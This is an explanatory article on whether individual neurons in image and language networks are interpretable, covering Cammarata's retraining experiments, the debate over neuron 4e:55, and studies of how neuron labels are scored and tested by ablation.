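According to DeepTech, Cammarata compared InceptionV1 with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design of similar size trained on the same data. ConvNeXt has residual connections, which let each layer add to the output of earlier layers instead of replacing it. Engineers introduced changes like this to help deep networks learn, not to make neurons easier to interpret. But with such changes, Cammarata found 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

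The last layer's neurons might be readable partly because they resemble ImageNet's 1,000 categories, whose scores are computed one step later. But closeness to the scores can't be the whole explanation, because the old network's last layer was just as close and its neurons were still hard to read.

When Cammarata retrained the original design without the improvements, its deep layers were still messy. He attributes this to an ordinary failure of learning that crowds the later layers, made worse by weak tools for inspecting them. He also traced the least readable neurons he could find in these networks and reports that they had grown into "reasonable, adjacent territory" rather than becoming arbitrary mixtures.

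These experiments are good evidence that a network of this size can classify ImageNet without tangled neurons, but much weaker evidence about 4e:55, because a newly trained network has different neurons. Its readable last layer would be compatible with either interpretation of a neuron in the original network.

In another experiment, Cammarata reduced layer 3b of InceptionV1, the early layer that contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so information could not bypass the small layer. If a network short of neurons packs unrelated features into the same neurons, these ten should have been heavily mixed.

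Instead, 雷峰网 reports that all ten were readable but broader than before. One responded to curves and rings in general and replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles. Two others covered round shapes that several neurons had previously divided between them. The smaller of his retrained networks also had broader neurons.

This result is evidence against the simplest version of superposition, in which any shortage of neurons leads to arbitrary mixtures of features. It is weaker evidence against the theory as Elhage and colleagues stated it, because they expect a network to pack features together only if those features are usually absent. Edges and broad curves are common in photographs, so an early layer with few neurons is a favourable case for Cammarata. Reducing a late layer to ten neurons would be a harder test, because dog heads and fireboats are much rarer than curves. The theory's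 toy models also had to reproduce every feature they were given, whereas a classifier only needs enough information to choose the right category and can discard details such as the exact angle of a curve.

雷峰网 also reports that sparse autoencoder features responded to a wider range of things than the original neurons did, several times wider in some measurements. People usually train autoencoders to get narrower features. The result also seems to conflict with the blind comparison by Kim and colleagues, in which people found autoencoder features clearly easier to interpret than neurons. However, Kim and colleagues studied a different kind of network, a transformer, and a feature can be broad but still easy to name.

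### How a neuron could grow from rapeseed to broccoli

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron extends its response from what it already detects to something related, and then from that to something else, "the way a tree branch sprouts sub-branches". In a language model, one neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

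雷峰网 gives the example of an image neuron that might begin by responding to fields of bright yellow rapeseed flowers. Its responses could then spread to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs photographed in flower fields, and eventually to green broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli might call the neuron polysemantic, but each step would make sense to someone who had watched its responses spread.

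Under superposition, two things share a neuron mainly because they rarely occur together, so a researcher who knows that one activates the neuron can infer almost nothing about the other. If recursive generalisation is right, a chain connects the things that share a neuron, and a researcher could use it to guess what else the neuron responds to.

A long enough chain can connect almost anything. Rapeseed and broccoli are also closely related plants, so a botanist could give a completely different explanation that fits just as well. A chain that somebody works out afterwards, from a neuron's final behaviour, is therefore weak evidence.

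Researchers can test the "iy" story better by saving copies of the network during training. According to that story, the neuron should respond to "iy" first, then to "diy", and last to the whole phrase. If it responded to the whole phrase before it responded to "diy", the story would be wrong. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow during training and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. The idea had already appeared in a little-noticed part of the 2021 work on CLIP's neurons, before he had watched any neurons grow.

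Even if he is right, short labels would still be inadequate. Someone who knows the neuron as "iy" will be surprised when it responds to "do it yourself", just as someone who knows a neuron as "cat" will be surprised when it responds to a car. Recursive generalisation explains why the responses belong together, but the explanation may take a paragraph.

### Who decides that a neuron is readable

*Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Other researchers were less impressed, according to MIT Technology Review reporting cited in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay offers little more than a hunch and leaves the hard problems as hard as before.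 Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that it gives the public an unrealistic impression, since by his estimate researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

Potts's objection seems too harsh for the image models. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, but he retrained networks and published one for others to browse, so he has more than a hunch. Hilton's objection is harder to answer, though it is compatible with the V shape. Even if we knew what every neuron responds to, we still wouldn't know how millions of weights combine those responses into a decision. Cammarata has conceded that some people took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

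Nanda's other complaint, which matters more for labels, is that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). The figure of 99 to 100% is Cammarata's own count, and he had already come to believe that networks are readable. The count for AlexNet came from crowd workers with no stake in the result. It would be easy to make the new count more convincing by showing raters photographs from the whole range of a neuron's activations and asking them whether a description fits. The raters would not know whether the photographs came from a neuron in the new network, a neuron in the old one or a random direction.

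In a preliminary audit of a language model, Cammarata's team estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. He acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on "what you view as 'one thing'". For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three. When he looked more closely at smaller samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. But that is a much lower standard than having one meaning, since the neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" would meet it. He doesn't think much in interpretability depends on where one draws the line between one thing and several, and cares more about why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for someone studying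 how networks learn, but anyone who wants to use a one-word label needs to know where that line is.

In November 2026 the dispute moved to more detailed measurements on language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised parts of one model raised its prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though some were "genuinely polysemantic". Written descriptions predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy, but the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, studied what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron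 was active for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, but it added the name "John" in both cases. On the other side, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models with the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 per token (a word or piece of a word) in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. The neurons may still be readable, but reading all the relevant ones is a much bigger job in larger models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and other unusual text, because explanations are most useful for cases nobody has examined yet.

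### What the pictures could not settle

For years, pictures supported the label "cats and cars" for this neuron, and now they support "V shape". The team that proposed the first label was careful and knew InceptionV1 better than almost anyone. Cammarata belonged to that team, so the new label can't be attributed to a rival group with different habits.

Calling a neuron "polysemantic" means that no common property explains its responses. This is hard to establish, partly because nobody can check every property that two sets of photographs might share. When researchers find no shared property, the neuron may have several meanings, or they may not have thought of the right property. The high-low frequency detectors in the same network were also puzzling until somebody came up with a description.

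The choice of photographs makes this worse. Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs of cats and 50 of fireboats, and 1% of each excite the neuron very strongly. The top of the list will contain about 100 cats and probably no fireboats. A viewer would call the neuron a cat neuron, even though a photograph of a fireboat is just as likely to excite it very strongly.

The label "V shape" has the opposite weakness, because Vs appear in many things, such as collars, rooftops, tree branches and open books. A viewer told to look for a V will find one in a large share of photographs, including many that don't activate the neuron. The new label is therefore convincing only if it also predicts which images leave the neuron inactive.

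### Testing for a V

A fair test needs images about which the two readings disagree.

| Test image | Expected activation if the neuron detects V shapes | Expected activation if it detects cats and cars |
|---|---|---|
| A V-shaped object unlike a cat or car, such as open scissors | High | Low |
| A plain drawn V | High | Low |
| A cat's face with a rounded outline | Low | High |
| A car with a rounded front | Low | High |
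| A cat's face with a pointed outline | High | High |

Drawn shapes worked well for the curve detectors. Here, a program could draw Vs at many angles and sizes, then gradually round off the point until each V became a U. If the new reading is right, the neuron's activation should fall as the point disappears. But a weak response to the drawings wouldn't refute the reading, because neurons in later layers often respond weakly to anything that doesn't look like a photograph. InceptionV1's face neuron, for example, responds weakly to drawn faces.

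A researcher could get around this problem by editing a photograph that strongly activates 4e:55, making the cat's face rounder while keeping its fur, eyes and whiskers. If the activation collapses, the neuron was responding to the outline. If it hardly changes, the first reading was closer to the truth. If it falls by half, the neuron responds to both the outline and the animal, and neither label is adequate.

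Whoever runs the test should choose the images before seeing any activations. If the flames and fireboats suggested the V, they can't also be used to test it. DeepTech describes a test of roughly the right form that Cammarata's team ran on a language model. One AI agent described a neuron, and a second agent, which saw only the description, wrote some texts that should activate the neuron and some near misses, which were similar in meaning but should not. In a sample of 200 random neurons, counting only the descriptions that could be properly evaluated, 76% of the texts meant to activate their neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the near misses. The near misses make this test demanding. For 4e:55, they would be photographs with cats, cars or symmetrical fronts but no sharp V.

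The earlier layers could provide separate evidence. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that splits a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons, according to which circuit in the earlier layers drives it. If cat faces and car fronts both excite 4e:55 through the same earlier neurons for slanted edges that meet at a point, that would strongly support the V interpretation. Separate circuits would be harder to interpret, because the neuron for dog heads facing either way also combines two circuits but is not called polysemantic.

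## How much of a neuron's behaviour a label describes

Researchers chose the labels "cats and cars" and "V shape" for neuron 4e:55 by studying what drives its activation to extreme values. But most photographs activate a neuron only weakly or moderately, and labelling methods usually ignore these cases. A label can therefore be right about the images that activate the neuron most and still leave out most of what the neuron does.

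Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's total effect on the network comes from the images that activate it most. They switched off the neurons of a ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Images included, strongest first | Share of effect, all layers | First layer | Last group of layers |
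|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 3% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 55% | 85% |

Image for image, the top 15 matter nearly nine times as much as the average, but there are very few of them.

This measure probably exaggerates the importance of weak activations. Oikarinen and Weng added up the size of every change, whether it helped or hurt the network, so small effects that would cancel out in the overall accuracy still counted. Tigges and colleagues, who looked at the net effect in a language model, found that weak activations made little difference. Weak activations may therefore matter a lot for predicting the network's exact output on each image, but much less for its overall accuracy.

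### Precision and recall

Suppose a neuron counts as active when its activation exceeds some threshold. A label's precision is the share of images activating the neuron that contain the labelled thing. Its recall is the share of images containing that thing that activate the neuron. Looking through top-activating images measures precision but not recall.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured precision and recall for about 5,200 neurons in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. One neuron looked like a monarch butterfly detector because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed monarchs, a precision of 98%. But the collection contained 1,241 monarchs, so recall at that threshold was only 5%. Activations for the other monarchs were spread over the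 neuron's whole range, and 72 of them were zero.

A lower threshold raises recall but also lets in other images. At the threshold that gave the best trade-off by one standard measure, more than 99% of the images that activated the neuron were not monarchs, largely because monarchs are rare. If 10% of the other photographs passed the threshold, they would number about 72,000, against at most 1,241 monarchs. The low recall is harder to explain this way. Even the best neuron in the study picked out only 8% of a category's images before an image from another category appeared.

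Gale and colleagues also examined the neurons that Network Dissection had scored highest for "bus" in two GoogLeNets and a VGG network. On average, images of buses activated these three neurons more than other images did. But none of the neurons reached the 75% precision that Zhou and colleagues had required of a detector, and one had no buses among the 60 images that activated it most.

These tests are a little harsh. ImageNet gives each photograph a single category, so a neuron's response to a bus in the background of a photograph of something else counts as a mistake. A neuron can also have a good label that isn't a category. Gale and colleagues suggest that the butterfly neuron responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things. If so, "monarch butterfly" is a bad label, but a good one may still exist.

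### Labels with several parts

One response is to write longer labels. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their program starts with single concepts, adds one more at each step, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU. For one neuron it produced "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" used logical formulas that combine concepts to label the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average intersection over union (IoU) was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Longer formulas added little. Allowing more concepts could not lower the score, because the program can always keep a shorter formula if a longer one does no better. Even with ten concepts, on average about nine tenths of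 the combined area of neuron and label was outside their overlap. The formulas also describe only the strongest 0.5% of a neuron's activations, the same cut-off that Network Dissection uses.

The formulas are most useful for correcting particular labels. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-part formula listed pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, excluded football fields, and scored 0.17. A person would probably shorten this to "sports field", but that is a new hypothesis because it also covers sports grounds that aren't in the formula.

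Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% included unrelated concepts. One meaningful combination was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These objects have little in common besides vertical rails, for which the data set had no label.

The search can miss the best formula because it keeps only ten candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this by splitting the IoU into contributions from parts of images with one concept and parts with several.

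Another approach is to label weak and strong activations separately. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and finds a formula for each. Oikarinen and Weng object that this gives a reader 15 concepts per neuron, which interact in complicated ways.

They prefer a weighted sum of concepts:

s(x) = w₁ P(c₁ | x) + w₂ P(c₂ | x) + …

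Here s(x) is the predicted activation on image x, P(c₁ | x) is the probability that the first concept is present, and w₁ is its weight. The probabilities come from people's annotations or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that estimates how well a phrase fits an image. The program learns the weights from 70% of the probe images and uses at most ten concepts. For one neuron, the sum began with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to dogs and similar animals. Labels based on its top images did not include these animals.

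### How well the labels predict activation

Oikarinen and Weng tested their sums against Network Dissection and two programs that don't need images with outlined objects. MILAN (2022) is a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of what neurons respond to, and it writes a phrase for a neuron's top 15 images. CLIP-Dissect (2023) starts with a list of words, uses CLIP to measure how well each word fits each probe image, and chooses the word that best fits the neuron's top 100 images.

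For each label, a second SigLIP model predicted the neuron's activation on new photographs, without access to the neuron. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

| Method | ResNet-50 (objects) | ResNet-18 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.22 |
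| Weighted sum, people's annotations | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so a prediction with a correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation, and one with 0.19 for less than 4%. The best method may have benefited from using SigLIP for both the labels and the test, but it kept its lead when Oikarinen and Weng made the predictions with a different kind of model.

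They also replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this disturbed the network:

score = 1 − Σ |L(predicted) − L(real)| / Σ |L(average) − L(real)|

L(real) is the network's ordinary loss on an image. L(predicted) is its loss when the neuron outputs the predicted activation, and L(average) is its loss when the neuron always outputs its average activation. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction no better than the average scores 0. The weighted sums with SigLIP averaged 0.07 in the last group of layers of the ResNet-50, and none of the three older methods scored much above 0.02. So replacing a neuron's output with the prediction from its best available description increased the loss only about 7% less than replacing it with a constant.

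### Testing labels with generated images

A program that can write any phrase may produce labels for which nobody has a collection of photographs. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the label to an image generator. It runs the generated images and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, then compares the neuron's activations. Its main score, the AUC, is the share of all pairs of one generated and one control image in which the generated image has the higher activation. A useless label scores about 0.5. Its other score, the mean activation difference, is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

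They checked the method on output neurons, whose correct labels are the names of ImageNet's categories. Correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and randomly chosen ones scored between 0.44 and 0.49. On neurons one step before the output, CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.78 and 0.95 in six networks. INVERT, which chooses the concept whose annotated images the neuron best separates from the rest, scored between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN scored between 0.44 and 0.65, not much better than chance. This may be partly because MILAN often writes phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard for the generator to draw. All the methods did worse in earlier layers.

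*LINE* uses an image generator to find labels as well as to test them. The program starts with ten ImageNet category names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. It gives a language model these names with their scores, and the model proposes a new concept. The generator produces five images of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model generates a concept meant to summarise the three best, and the program keeps the highest-scoring concept overall.

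For one neuron, the highest-scoring starting names were "pool table" (0.88) and "dumbbell" (0.72). In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. Its final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66, so "weightlifting" became the label. For about a quarter of the neurons, a label from the language model scored higher than any name on the fixed list.

*LINE* reports an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. But the average correlation between its labels and the neurons' activations on real photographs is only about 0.05. When the program kept the best starting name, the AUC was 0.90 and the correlation was almost the same as with all ten rounds. The language model's proposals therefore led to images that activate the neurons more strongly, but hardly helped predict their activations in general.

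These correlations can be compared only within one paper. CLIP-Dissect scores 0.19 on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in Oikarinen and Weng's test and 0.03 in *LINE*, although both tests used the same version of SigLIP.

### Comparing images that look alike

If most of the images that activate a neuron most strongly show a spider on its web, the labels "spider" and "web" both fit. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* also uses similar-looking images that activate the neuron weakly as evidence when choosing a label.

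The program takes a neuron's top 30 images. For each one, it finds the most similar image, as judged by CLIP, among those that activate the neuron less than average. CLIP represents each image as a list of numbers, which the program treats as a direction of length 1. If p is the direction for the activating image and n the direction for its partner, the program calculates

v = p − γ (p · n) n

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared content to remove. Suppose that p is 0.6 parts "web" and 0.8 parts "spider", with the two at right angles, and that the partner shows only a spider. Before the subtraction, "spider" is the better match. With γ = 1, the subtraction leaves 0.6 parts "web" and no spider. The program averages the results over all 30 pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and chooses the label that fits best.

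For one feature of a sparse autoencoder, the subtraction changed the label from "spider" to "spider web". Generated images of webs activated the feature much more than generated images of spiders did, and one of its top images showed a web with no spider. The method can also remove too much. For a feature that responded to elephants, the partners were other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting them removed what made the elephant an animal, so the program chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

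A model that describes images can propose better candidate labels when asked what the activating images in these same pairs contain that their partners lack. With these extra candidates, generated images of the chosen labels activated ResNet-50 neurons to an average of 41% of their highest activation on the probe set, compared with 39% for CLIP-Dissect's labels and 35% for those from Oikarinen and Weng's method. But Oikarinen and Weng's method did best on correlation with activations on real photographs, with 0.28 against 0.26, averaged over all the networks tested. This is consistent with how the methods work, because theirs learns from the whole range of activations and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* learns mainly from the highest ones.

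### Scores that miss a bad label

The choice of score matters because some scores barely change when a label is wrong. Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs and a neuron is active on exactly the 100 that contain a lamp. The right label is "lamp". "Household object" is too broad and fits 1,000 photographs, including all 100 with a lamp. "Desk lamp" is too narrow and fits only 40 of the 100. The last column applies CoSy's AUC to these photographs, counting ties as half.

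| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | Correlation | CoSy's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Household object | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Desk lamp | 40% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.997 |

The labels "lamp" and "household object" have the same precision, because every photograph that activates the neuron contains both. Replacing "lamp" with "desk lamp" gives the same recall and nearly the same AUC in CoSy.

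Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests and applied them to 18 ways of scoring labels. The missing-labels test deletes half of a concept's annotations at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds false annotations until the concept appears twice as common, which imitates one that is too broad. A score passes if it falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. The table gives results for real neurons in image and language models. (Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron.)

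| Score | Fell when annotations were missing | Fell when there were extra annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 100% |
| CoSy's AUC | 53% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation, half top and half random images | 88% | 60% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation, all images | 99% | 100% |

Five measures passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and F1, which combines precision and recall. Correlation failed, however, when the sample contained too many top images. Plain accuracy failed both tests because most images neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept, and these easy cases outweigh the rest. Most of the failures occurred with rarely active neurons, which is a serious problem for sparse autoencoders because they are trained to have rarely active features.

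Passing these tests doesn't prove that a score is good, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons whose correct labels they knew, such as output neurons. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, on a scale up to 1. Correlation did best with 0.88, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.76 for CoSy's AUC.

Any test that uses only images generated from the label is poor at detecting what the label leaves out. If neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, generated cats will excite it, and "cat" will get a high AUC. A few cars among the control images would hardly lower that score. *LINE* acknowledges that CoSy's scores fail some of these tests, which is why it also reports correlations. *LINE*'s AUC of 0.95 is good evidence that the labels name something that excites the neurons, but not that they name everything that does.

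### What the images and the word list leave out

Every method so far depends on a collection of images, a source of candidate labels, or both. The vertical-rails neuron had no accurate one-word label because nobody had annotated rails. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* began with only eight diagnoses as candidate labels. When a language model compared the paired images and proposed more candidates, correlations rose by about a third on average across the labelling methods. The neurons were the same, so the original list had limited how well the labels could fit them.

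Programs that write their own phrases reduce this problem but don't remove it. *LINE* performed poorly on a feature related to graduation clothes, apparently because none of its starting names led the language model toward the right concept. It also needs an image generator that can draw the concept, which rules out many medical and satellite images.

A label can also depend on which images are in the probe set. Yan and colleagues tested this by randomly resampling the original set's images 100 times, with repeats allowed, and relabelling neurons in a ResNet-50 each time. Network Dissection's labels were fairly stable. CLIP-Dissect's varied more and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of labels for each neuron, adding the most frequent ones until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. They can guarantee a minimum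 probability that the set contains the right label, but only if the right label was among the candidates.

This kind of stability is useful but limited, because redrawing images from a collection never adds a kind of image that the collection lacks. All 100 runs can therefore produce the same label even if that label fails on images from another source.

### What would show that a label is complete

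A complete label would let someone predict the neuron's activation without observing the neuron. A test of the label should use new images from several sources that cover the whole range of activations in their natural proportions. The correlation between predicted and real activations should be close to 1. Replacing the neuron's activations with the predictions should barely change the network's output, giving a score near 1 on Oikarinen and Weng's replacement test. Adding more concepts to the label should not noticeably improve the predictions.

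A low score can be partly due to errors in the test. In current tests, a model such as SigLIP judges how much "snowmobile" or "fur texture" an image contains, and its mistakes lower the label's score. Running the same test on output neurons, whose labels are known, would show roughly by how much. If correct labels for output neurons scored 0.8, for example, a score of 0.07 for the other labels would mostly reflect what they leave out. If they scored 0.1, the test would reveal little about the labels until someone found a better way to make the predictions.

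## Whether a labelled neuron does the work its name suggests

A neuron can respond to every dog in ImageNet even if the network doesn't need that neuron to recognise dogs, because later layers may ignore it or get the same information from other neurons. In a blog post about neurons that prefer one category of image, Meta AI (2020) asked whether that preference helps the network classify images or is only a by-product.

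Some tests that researchers call causal show what in an image makes a neuron respond, but not how that response affects the rest of the network. One test in *LINE* uses an image-editing model to remove only the labelled object from a photograph, then checks whether the neuron's activation falls. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generates images from a proposed label and measures how often they activate the neuron strongly. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, images of a "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and images of "small round beards" had a rate of 0.26, although both labels came from the neuron's own high-activation images. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons contribute nothing to a network's decisions, and they keep only neurons whose highest activations are far above their median. A neuron could pass that filter and still have no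 effect on any decision.

Researchers can test a neuron's effect directly by ablating it, which means fixing its output at zero. If the network relies on that neuron to recognise dogs, ablation should make it miss more of them.

### Selective neurons that the network can spare

To find out whether neurons with a strong preference matter more than others, researchers need a number for the preference. The usual one is the class selectivity index:

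SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's mean activation on images of the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on images of all other classes. If a neuron averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else, its index is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the neuron has the same average for every class, and 1 if it is active for only one class.

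The classes are the categories the network chooses between, so the index doesn't measure how good a label is. In a scene classifier, a lamp neuron would respond in bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms, so its index could be low even if "lamp" described it perfectly.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed neurons one at a time from three kinds of network and measured how much the error on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, so selectivity predicted almost none of the damage. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relationship came from the early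 layers, and the later layers, where most object detectors are, showed none. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons again did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that depended heavily on individual neurons were worse at classifying new images. They trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 and removed more and more neurons from each. The five networks that generalised best withstood the removals better than the five that generalised worst. They concluded that studying highly selective neurons, or synthesising the images that excite them most, may be misleading. However, they had measured selectivity for classes only, and cautioned that their results might not extend to neurons selective for features. Many neuron labels name features, such as fur or wheels.

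### A scene classifier without its bed neuron

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied later the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed the finding about overall accuracy but also measured accuracy on each class. They took an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and removed a neuron that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. More than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

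Both findings can be true because overall accuracy is an average over all the classes. If one class out of 365 loses 50 points, the average falls by only 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Removing a selective neuron may cause the same total loss as removing an unselective one, but concentrated in a few classes instead of spread over many. Some classes also improve when neurons are removed, which hides part of the loss. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports such improvements in VGG-19 after removing 10% or 25% of a layer's filters. Averaging explains the ImageNet result better than the results on digits and CIFAR-10, because with ten classes a 50-point loss in one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points.

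A loss of 23 points is 46 of a class's 200 test images, which is hard to explain by chance alone, even though the worst-hit of 365 classes will always lose a few images by chance. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on random directions, obtained by rotating the layer's axes. Removing a random direction did less damage to its worst-hit class than removing a neuron did.

They then tested whether labels predict which class is hit hardest. They scored each neuron against Network Dissection's concepts and trained a simple program to predict the worst-hit class from those scores. Trained on three copies of the network, the program was right for 39% of the neurons in two other copies, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the concepts a neuron matches are related to what the network uses it for. A one-word label would probably predict less well, because the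 program used each neuron's scores on all the concepts. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that the worst-hit class isn't always the one the neuron responds to most strongly.

### Twenty neurons against 492

Recognising a scene usually takes more than one neuron. Zhou's team removed neurons one after another, choosing those whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five neurons and more than 40 after ten. Removing random neurons made almost no difference.

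Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this experiment to a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scene classes. For each class, they ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt accuracy on training images. They then removed groups of neurons, without retraining the network, and tested it on new images. The test for ski resorts was to distinguish them from all other scenes, balanced so that guessing scores 50%.

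| Neurons removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the top four neurons lowered the ski resort score to 64.0%. Other scenes gave similar results. Without its 20 most important neurons, the average class scored 53.0%, and without the other 492 it lost only 3.6 points. So each class depends mostly on a small group of neurons, and the group differs from class to class. This is why the network can hardly classify anything else with only the 20 neurons for ski resorts.

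The labels of the top four neurons were snow, mountains, houses and trees, which make sense for a ski resort. But Bau and colleagues chose these neurons by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy on the class, and looked at the labels afterwards. A reader could also have found "houses" and "trees" reasonable for a village or a park. In a comparison across classes, they found that neurons in the top four for many classes tended to match their labels better.

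Another experiment in the same study started from the labels, this time in a network that generates pictures of churches. Bau's team switched off the 20 neurons that best matched trees. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, buildings stayed the same, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. This is stronger evidence for the labels, because the team chose the neurons by their label, and the label matched what disappeared. Nearly half the tree pixels remained, so other neurons must also contribute to drawing trees.

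The team also tested the classifier without removing any neurons. They altered a photograph of a ski resort, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The alteration lowered the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree neurons and raised those of the neurons for beds, people's heads and sofas. Across more than 1,000 altered images, the neurons whose activations changed most were the ones the team had found, through ablation, to be important to the original class or to the wrong one.

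### Networks trained to be less selective

Ablation shows what a finished network loses without a neuron. It can't show whether the network had to develop selective neurons in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos changed the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × (mean selectivity index)

The mean covers all the convolutional layers but not the output layer, which has to be selective. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different random starts for each value of α.

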